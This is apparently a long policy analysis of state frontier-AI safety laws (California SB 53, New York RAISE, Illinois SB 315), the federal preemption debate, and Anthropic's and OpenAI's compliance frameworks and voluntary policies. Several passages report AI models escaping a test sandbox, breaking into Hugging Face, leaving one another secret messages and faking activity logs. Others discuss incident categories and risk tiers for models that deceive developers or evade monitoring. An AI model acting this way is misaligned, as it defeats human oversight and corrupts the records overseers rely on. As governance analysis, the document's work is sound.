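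Outsiders often cannot tell whether such a statement is true, so employees matter a great deal. The act protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they have reasonable cause to believe it occurred. Breaking the framework violates the act, so such an employee at Larkfield who knew that nobody had sent the model to the laboratory could report it. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors.

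### What counts as an incident

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can report incidents too, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. There are four kinds of incident:

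- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it.

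In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. It was a serious loss of control, but nobody died or was hurt. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

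KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explained this partly by saying that the act excludes safety evaluations. But the exclusion applies only to the deception category, and only when the evaluation is designed to elicit deception. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Mission Local reported that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception meant to undermine monitoring. There was at least an argument that OpenAI had to report the incident, although this would also have required showing that the deception materially increased the risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

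OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the event, as GovAI noted in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, but in the view of California, OpenAI's home state, the company had no duty to report it there. Shortly before passing SB 53, legislators had narrowed some of its incident categories to cases of actual harm. That spares developers from reporting trivial failures, but the state may not hear about the near misses from which it might learn most.

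### Penalties, and how the duty compares with Europe's

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. It can incur one by:

- failing to publish or send a document that the act requires;
- making a forbidden false or misleading statement;
- failing to report an incident;
- failing to comply with its own framework.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty. The act does not specify how to count violations, so a developer that broke the same promise in ten releases might owe $10 million or $1 million.

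Late amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. That is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer making just over $500 million, and 0.002% for one making $50 billion. The EU's maximum of 3% would come to $1.5 billion for the larger company. A company of that size could treat the Californian fine as a minor expense, but would probably care more about the lawsuit, which could expose internal documents and publicize its broken promise.

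| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Developers that supply models with systemic risk in the EU, presumed above 10^25 operations; the framework duty itself applies to those that sign the safety and security chapter | Developers of models above 10^26 operations whose group had over $500 million in revenue the year before |
| **What is published** | A summary of the framework, only if necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | The framework, with redactions, and a transparency report for each release |
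| **Who receives the rest** | The AI Office receives the unredacted framework and the model reports | No agency routinely receives the unredacted framework; the Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and summaries of internal risks |
| **First date** | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

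SB 53 provides for more public disclosure than the EU rules, which give the regulator more information to use in oversight. A developer subject to both must publish its framework to comply with SB 53 and justify it to an official to comply with the EU rules.

### What SB 1047 would have added

SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set part of the standard in law by forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Osmond's vague framework would have protected the company less under that rule, because the state could have challenged the release itself.

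The bill would also have required developers to get an independent audit every year from 1 January 2026. According to the summary on LegiPlex, a database of legislation, a developer would have had to keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the Attorney General on request. SB 53 requires a developer to describe its use of outside assessors but does not require it to hire any.

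SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down. An early version of SB 53 would have made developers disclose information about this ability without requiring them to have it, according to an earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final act does not mention shutdown. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objected that the act provides for no emergency response, so a government that learned of an imminent catastrophe would have no new power to act.

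Senator Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in. He may be right about its scope, but it is harder to judge whether the bill would have prevented the break-in. Its first yearly audits would have been due during 2026, and an auditor might not have examined OpenAI's test environment before the models escaped from it. The bill would more clearly have helped outsiders find out what happened afterwards. OpenAI chose to admit independent investigators and limited what they could examine, whereas SB 1047 would have given the Attorney General a right to see an auditor's full report.

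LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) observed that Newsom has since moved back towards parts of the bill he rejected. His *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), issued on 18 September, asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside developers' laboratories, having them check safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of a reportable incident.

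The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than the order. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) proposes that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". It also proposes independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown. Under state standards, developers would lose much of the advantage of writing a vague framework, because they would no longer choose the only rules that bind them.

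These proposals need legislation. A related law, SB 813, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a system for approving independent organisations to assess AI models. But the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* describes the system as voluntary, and the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria the organisations must meet.

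## New York, Illinois and the possibility of a federal law

New York and Illinois have passed laws modelled on SB 53, so a developer with a framework for California already has most of what those laws require. New York also requires faster incident reporting and adds a supervising office, and Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. Congress has several times considered overriding such state laws but has not done so.

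### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As passed, the bill would have barred releases of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In this respect it was closer to the vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, only after lawmakers agreed to change it. In a memorandum quoted in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a summary by the law firm DWT, she complained of "broad compliance obligations" without "adequate specificity". Lawmakers introduced the agreed changes on 6 January 2026 and Hochul signed them on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. The amending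 law, which the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page reproduces, repealed the original article and replaced it with a new one. The stricter version was therefore law for three months but never took effect.

| | RAISE as passed in June 2025 | RAISE as amended in March 2026 | Same as SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who has the main duties** | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, and of some cheaper "distilled" models, which learn from a larger model's outputs | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue the year before | Yes |
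| **Release of a dangerous model** | Barred in some cases | No bar | Yes |
| **Casualties that make a risk catastrophic** | 100 | More than 50 | Yes |
| **Loss of control over a model** | Not a listed risk | A listed risk | Yes |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if someone may soon die or be seriously hurt | No, California normally allows 15 days |

Most of these details come from *Toward a Federal Framework* by CSIS, a Washington think tank, which compares six state bills with the EU Code, the Seoul pledge and a proposal by Anthropic. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", in which other states' bills moved towards California's mild text once it was settled. New York also dropped whistleblower protections and compulsory outside evaluation. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audit requirement to months of negotiations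 with "heavy industry influence". The two explanations are compatible, since companies that wanted a weaker bill could point to the one California had already enacted.

The ban on dangerous releases was the most important provision New York gave up. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, agrees with Ziosi and colleagues that regulation should start with transparency, since AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules. CSIS gives a reason to want more than transparency. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its ability to find security flaws, and offered it only to vetted organisations. No authority could have forced Anthropic to withhold the model, and CSIS points out that another company might have decided differently.

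I find the second argument stronger for this rule. A ban on releases that pose an unacceptable risk does not have to prescribe any test or safeguard, so it need not go out of date as quickly as a technical standard. Someone would still have to decide which risks are unacceptable, which is perhaps what Hochul meant by a lack of specificity.

### What New York still requires

Davis Polk's *New York joins California* explains that New York's final act requires a large frontier developer to implement, publish and follow a framework. The developer must also disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. California has both requirements too.

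Supervision differs more, because the act creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, and gives the department broad power to write and enforce rules. Large developers must file disclosure statements with the office and pay towards its costs. According to a summary of the amending bill on BillTrack50, a legislative database, the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the effective date is 1 January 2027.

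The disclosure statements could show which companies the law applies to. CSIS used public estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which in May 2026 listed only three models above 10^26 operations, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. That is almost certainly too few, since Anthropic has written a framework specifically to comply with SB 53. Developers often don't disclose their training compute, so outside estimates can miss a company that knows it is covered.

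The power to write rules could matter more in the long run. New York's regulator may be able to specify some of what the statute leaves vague, whereas California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change the law. A framework that satisfies both states in January 2027 might later need changes for New York alone.

### Illinois and the independent audit

The Illinois legislature completed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 29 May 2026, the date LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives for the final text. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, according to the law firm article *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), though another firm, Latham & Watkins, gives 7 July. The act made Illinois the first state to require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year.

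Most of the Illinois act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit duty begins a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the framework provisions also start on the later date, which would mean developers have no Illinois deadline for their frameworks until 2028.

The annual audit in Illinois checks whether the company has followed its own framework. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, promised to have an outside laboratory repeat its biological weapons tests before every release. An auditor would ask for the laboratory's reports and find none. California's Attorney General would need a reason to investigate before discovering this.

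Illinois has made it easier to catch a company breaking its safety commitments, but it does not require those commitments to be good. The audit would therefore be much less useful against Larkfield's rival Osmond, which promised only to involve outside experts "where appropriate". An auditor could confirm that Osmond had considered involving them and decided against it.

Auditors are legally required to report non-compliance and can face penalties if they fail to do their job. CSIS worries that this will discourage independent researchers from evaluating models, in a field that is still small. The concern is reasonable, but an auditor who is paid by the developer and risks nothing by approving everything would be little better than no auditor. The extra year before the first audits gives firms some time to build up the staff they need.

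NYU Stern reports that the technology industry, except for Anthropic and OpenAI, lobbied hard against the bill. Illinois kept its audit requirement while New York and California dropped theirs, so the lock-in effect that CSIS describes has limits. A Michigan bill would also require audits, but it is far from final approval.

Illinois goes beyond California in a few other ways:

- Developers must report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or 24 if death or serious injury is imminent, according to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). CSIS gives the ordinary deadline as 15 days, which is California's rule.
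- Developers have wider duties to handle reports from whistleblowers inside the company, and cities and counties cannot make AI rules of their own, as DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.
- The maximum penalty rises from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, as in New York. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act.

### What a Californian framework would still lack

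If Larkfield wrote its framework in January 2026 with only SB 53 in mind, it would have to change any passage that gives staff 15 days to report an incident, because New York will allow three. It would also need to file a disclosure statement and budget for the new office's fees, but neither belongs in the framework. For Illinois, it would need to find an auditor by 2028 and keep records the auditor can check. Its thresholds, tests and safeguards could stay as they were.

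New York's deadline had probably not prompted anyone to publish a framework by early December 2026, because the law was not yet in force and the companies it covered had been subject to nearly the same duty in California for eleven months. CSIS's comparison, which runs to June 2026, does not identify any framework written for New York. OpenAI has publicly named both RAISE and SB 315, but in a policy announcement rather than a framework. It is unclear whether any developer has named either law in a framework, and a company could also shorten a reporting deadline to suit New York without saying why.

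The effect of New York's law may be hard to see even after 1 January 2027. A developer that revises its framework that month could be responding to the law or completing the yearly review that SB 53 requires.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which lawyers call preemption. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, but dropped it. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, counted two failed attempts at preemption in Congress by spring 2026.

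President Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed RAISE. It directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstructed a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order also set up a task force to sue states and outlined limits on federal funding for those with "onerous" laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needs the courts or Congress to override one.

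The federal government has had some success in court. The Justice Department intervened in a case against Colorado's AI law, and Colorado's Attorney General agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Three days later, the court blocked enforcement completely (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Colorado's law deals mainly with automated decisions about people, such as those on jobs and housing, so the case is weak evidence of whether a court would block a duty to publish a safety framework.

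In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override existing and future state ones. The most developed response is the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. It would require transparency and incident reports from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers and set up independent verification organisations. In exchange, it would suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. One safety group objected that the draft did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

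OpenAI's own proposal, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), came out the same week. It calls for a national framework based on the "emerging consensus" in the California, New York and Illinois laws. OpenAI calls this approach "reverse federalism". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), in a commentary on the blueprint, describes it as codifying the state laws and then preempting the states. The blueprint would also strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests advanced models, and prepare the rest of government for threats from AI.

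The effect of this proposal depends on how Congress defines the consensus. All three laws require a published framework, but only Illinois requires an audit. If Congress copied everything in the three laws, every large developer in the country would need an auditor. Illinois would lose its audit requirement, the strongest part of its law, if Congress copied only the requirements common to all three.

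The administration has meanwhile preferred voluntary measures. After Mythos, it briefly considered making developers submit their most capable models for review before release, but its June order made this optional. In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment on independent audits and internal controls. Duball described the commitment as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

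Senator Maria Cantwell proposed another federal framework in the autumn. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that any such law must override state laws, because rules that vary by state are costly and confusing. That argument is weaker for safety frameworks than for most areas of AI law, because a company can satisfy all three states with much the same framework, even though their reporting deadlines and audit rules differ.

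Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) sees an appetite for heavier regulation among the new members but notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. A strict federal law therefore looks unlikely in the near term, and a compromise would probably have to resemble what the states already require.

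### Whether to wait for Congress

A developer that expects preemption has a reason to postpone spending on state rules. Suppose Congress passed a three-year override on 1 March 2027 that covered the Illinois audit. Larkfield would escape the audits due in 2028 and 2029, and if it had already spent $2 million preparing for them, most of that money would be wasted. If it instead waited until mid-2027 to start preparing, it would probably still be ready for the 2028 audit.

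The state laws add to this incentive. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three let a developer meet certain duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. A new federal standard could therefore replace some of the procedures a company had built for the states, even without preemption.

But developers have little reason to wait for a federal law before writing a safety framework. California already requires one and can fine a company that lacks it, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect before the new Congress first meets. The main federal proposals would also keep some form of the transparency duty, so a developer that waited would at best face a federal framework requirement instead of a state one.

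Writing one document for all the states is easier than writing one for each. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated and as forming a "coherent compliance regime". A developer can adopt the shortest reporting deadline everywhere so that it doesn't have to explain why it promises more to one state than to another.

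A single document also raises the penalty for breaking a promise. If Larkfield skipped its outside tests in 2027, it could violate both the California and New York laws, with a combined maximum penalty of $2 million for a first violation, or $4 million if New York treated it as a repeat. Illinois could add its own penalty once its framework duty applies. Each new state that copies SB 53 also adds another official who can sue, which gives developers another reason to prefer Osmond's wording.

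## Compliance documents kept beside voluntary policies: Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect, and either could have declared its existing policy to be the framework the law requires. Both ended up writing a separate compliance document for regulators and keeping the older framework as a voluntary policy, which they can change whenever they like. California can fine a company for breaking promises in its compliance document but not, in most cases, for breaking those in its voluntary policy.

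### Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The framework covers cyber offence, AI sabotage, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Anthropic uses tiers to evaluate what its models can do in these areas. It also describes its safeguards, how it protects model weights and how it responds to safety incidents, as SB 53 requires. Anthropic's announcement gives only this outline and doesn't explain what a model would have to do to reach a particular tier.

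Anthropic announced at the same time that its Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy". The policy would reflect what the company considers best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law. The word "differs" allows the voluntary policy to cover less than the law does.

Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers less than its compliance document in some places, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The policy uses the term for extreme harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". If a model attacked a hospital network without human oversight and 60 people died, that would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but probably not under the Responsible Scaling Policy. The compliance document therefore has to address many disasters that the voluntary policy can ignore.

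Anthropic does not appear to have announced a new version of its compliance framework since then. It must review the framework at least once a year, so the first review should fall around the end of 2026.

### How Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause

Anthropic has changed its voluntary policy much more. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

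Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which a step that would help if everyone took it can backfire if only one party does. If one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

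Anthropic now commits to delaying development and deployment in only two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model. Version 3.0 of its policy defined this as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
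- **All its competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and three rivals all have highly capable models, and two of the rivals can show that they have contained the risk but the third cannot. Because Anthropic is not ahead, that one rival is enough to leave it with no commitment to delay. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Rivals rarely publish the state of their unreleased models, so clear evidence about all of them may be hard to get.

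The value of the old promise is less clear. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the policy always had an escape clause. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". The second version extended this to cases where another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but came round to it, mainly because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than retain a promise it would not follow.

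That is a fair defence of the rewrite, but Anthropic previously had to justify lowering its safeguards in response to a competitor. Now it starts from less demanding safeguards and commits to stronger ones mainly if competitors adopt them or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals do. But it moved a much higher security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing model weights, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain whether the benefits justify it. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals, which Anthropic describes as "not hard commitments".

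The rewrite also removed a requirement that was close to applying. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached that threshold, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement.

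Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 despite the change, but a voluntary policy still lets a company remove a rule just before it would apply.

Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since February:

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarified the threshold for automated AI research, and stated that Anthropic may pause even when no commitment requires it |
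| 3.2 | 29 April | Allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and refined the rules for reporting on individual models between Risk Reports |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revised the AI research threshold again, reduced how many employees must receive completely unredacted Risk Reports, and required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version |

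Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the newest listed in METR's *Published company policies*. In that version, Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in situations other than the two above. This commitment is weaker than the one Anthropic made before February, since the company could keep it by considering a pause and deciding against one.

The EU Code of Practice still commits Anthropic to something closer to the old rule. It bans companies from proceeding when risks are unacceptable, with no exception for those whose competitors are careless. Anthropic's legal commitments on pausing may therefore now be stricter than its voluntary ones, although it still defines "acceptable" for itself.

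### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI published its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026. OpenAI describes it as both its SB 53 framework and the public summary of the framework it must keep under the EU Code. The AI Office is entitled to the full version.

The document sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks:

| Risk | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
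|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Gives help no better than public sources, or technical help with known methods of attack | Removes bottlenecks for small groups, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
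| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear** | Gives little advantage over a search engine, or minor help to experts | Enables people with basic technical training to make known biological or chemical threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| **Loss of control** | Does complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of test and monitoring | Beats the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot rule out that it is evading control |

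Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests it against preset scores that would suggest it has reached a new tier. A low score can help rule that out, but a high score does not prove it, so OpenAI also considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It treats test results as the minimum the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence.

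OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels until it has added enough safeguards. SB 53 makes that promise enforceable, but enforcing it would be difficult because OpenAI's document does not specify which safeguards apply to which tier, so California's Attorney General would have to show that OpenAI had misjudged the evidence as a whole.

Some other passages are even harder to violate. OpenAI says it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", so it could consult nobody and still comply. That is even looser than the promise by the hypothetical company Osmond to involve experts "where appropriate".

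The section on security is more definite. OpenAI encrypts the weights of unreleased models, restricts who can reach them, and runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) that limit outgoing connections by default. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in less than two months after publishing this description. A sandbox can fail, but an investigator could at least check whether OpenAI had set up the restrictions it described.

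OpenAI handles incidents under a separate internal plan. Staff assess each possible incident, investigate its cause, contain it, and decide whether the law requires a report. The public document describes these steps but not how OpenAI judges an incident's severity.

### Manipulation and internal models

The EU Code requires signatories to set risk tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI's document has a heading for this risk but no tiers, and OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. This is plausible for influence campaigns, which depend on how people use a model across many accounts and audiences. The full version given to the AI Office may contain tiers that the public summary leaves out.

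OpenAI also attributes its caution to how new this area of risk is. This reason is less convincing because the company had tracked persuasion, a closely related ability, until April 2025, and recent models had already reached "medium" risk by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025).

Coverage of internal models is also limited. OpenAI applies its risk assessment process to released models and "in some cases" to models it uses internally, but for internal models it assesses only the risk that a model gets around human oversight. If OpenAI staff were using an unreleased model that could help design a dangerous pathogen, the process described in the document would not clearly cover the risk that an employee might misuse it.

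SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. OpenAI has addressed evading oversight, the act's example, but not much of the wider category of internal-use risk. The gap matters in practice because one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). However, that incident was at least partly a failure of oversight, so it probably falls within the part OpenAI covers.

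Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports go further on this point. They cover internal models that could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage, or of speeding up AI research, than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds that it is using such a model and has not yet published an analysis of those risks, it must do so within 30 days.

### What OpenAI used between January and May

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework almost five months after SB 53 took effect. No known OpenAI document or statement from January 2026 names the framework the company was relying on at the time.

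OpenAI's published framework under SB 53 was most likely the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by not following that policy when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the group had misinterpreted the policy and said it was "confident in our compliance". Nolan does not report OpenAI making the simpler argument that the policy was voluntary and outside the law. That argument would have been awkward because OpenAI would have had to identify another published framework.

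If the Preparedness Framework did fill this role, it was legally binding from 1 January to 28 May, although OpenAI had written it five months before Newsom signed the act. Replacing it would have been a material change, which a developer must publicly justify within 30 days. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said it wanted to show how its practices align with emerging laws, but did not mention an earlier SB 53 framework or give a reason for replacing one.

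### Cyber offence in all four documents

Cyber offence shows how differently the two companies have divided their promises.

| | Compliance document | Voluntary policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Lists cyber offence as a risk and evaluates models for it using tiers | Has had no cyber threshold since version 3.0 |
| **OpenAI** | Defines three tiers, without assigning safeguards to each | Has "High" and "Critical" levels, each with its own requirement for safeguards |

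Anthropic's earlier voluntary policy listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment, not as a full category. Version 3.0 removed cyber operations, along with radiological and nuclear risks. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic gave no reason, and suggest that the company may no longer expect these risks to cause catastrophic harm.

Less than two months after that version took effect, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model over the cyber risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold that would have required this, and the July version still has none. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to a promise about cyberattacks must therefore rely on the compliance document, which California can enforce.

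OpenAI's voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework, is more demanding than its compliance document. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires them during development. These levels appear to correspond to Tiers 2 and 3 of the compliance document, but that document has no equivalent rule for safeguards during development at Tier 3. It lets OpenAI approve further development when the risk is acceptable, but doesn't explicitly commit the company to stop when it isn't.

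OpenAI has applied both levels this year. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in the model's system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out, so it activated the safeguards as a precaution.

In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming system, Astra, might have reached the critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The rewrite could make the rules stricter, and a serious security breach is a good reason to revisit them. But OpenAI was reconsidering its most demanding cyber rule at about the time the rule first seemed likely to apply, and it could change the rule without a regulator's permission.

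### The case for two documents

The companies mainly argue that laws cover only some of what a safety policy should do. OpenAI points out that the Preparedness Framework does not depend on a legal compute threshold and can use its own definition of catastrophic risk. OpenAI could therefore apply it to a dangerous model trained with much less than 10^26 operations, which is an advantage as compute becomes a worse guide to capability.

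Anthropic wants to keep the Responsible Scaling Policy focused on its "most central measures" for the worst risks, rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". Those measures would be harder to find in a document that also had to cover incident reports, legal definitions and the requirements of several governments.

Separate documents can also encourage companies to make precise promises and admit when they miss them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal danger.

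If that policy had been its framework under SB 53, each lapse could have been a violation, and a cautious lawyer would have removed the deadline beforehand.

Anthropic's voluntary policy goes beyond the law in some respects. Anthropic publishes each new version by the day it takes effect, while SB 53 allows 30 days after a material change. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's Risk Reports seem to contain much of the information in the summaries that developers must send to California every quarter. California keeps those summaries confidential, while Anthropic publishes its reports with redactions.

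### The stricter promise may be the unenforceable one

The freedom companies have under a voluntary policy makes it useful but also unreliable. For example, OpenAI's rule on safeguards during the development of Critical models addresses dangers that can arise before a release decision, such as a model escaping during testing. But the rule is in OpenAI's voluntary policy, which the company can ignore or rewrite without violating its SB 53 framework.

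Anthropic made a good case for legal duties when it published its compliance document. It wrote that SB 53 would ensure that companies' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models improved or competition grew. Sixty-seven days later, it gave up its own best-known commitment, citing competition. It did so openly and at length, but that commitment had never been part of its compliance document.

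Including the promise in the compliance document would not necessarily have saved it. Anthropic published the new version and its reasons for the change, which is all that SB 53 would have required. Including the promise would have mattered if Anthropic had kept it on paper and then broken it, because the Attorney General could have sued over a breach of the compliance document, while a breach of a voluntary policy would mostly have brought bad publicity.

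Keeping two documents also makes it harder for outsiders to know what a company has to do. Williams and Freund report that many people believed Anthropic's promise to pause was binding despite the escape clause, and that Anthropic did not correct them. A customer who reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework today could similarly, and wrongly, assume that California enforces it.

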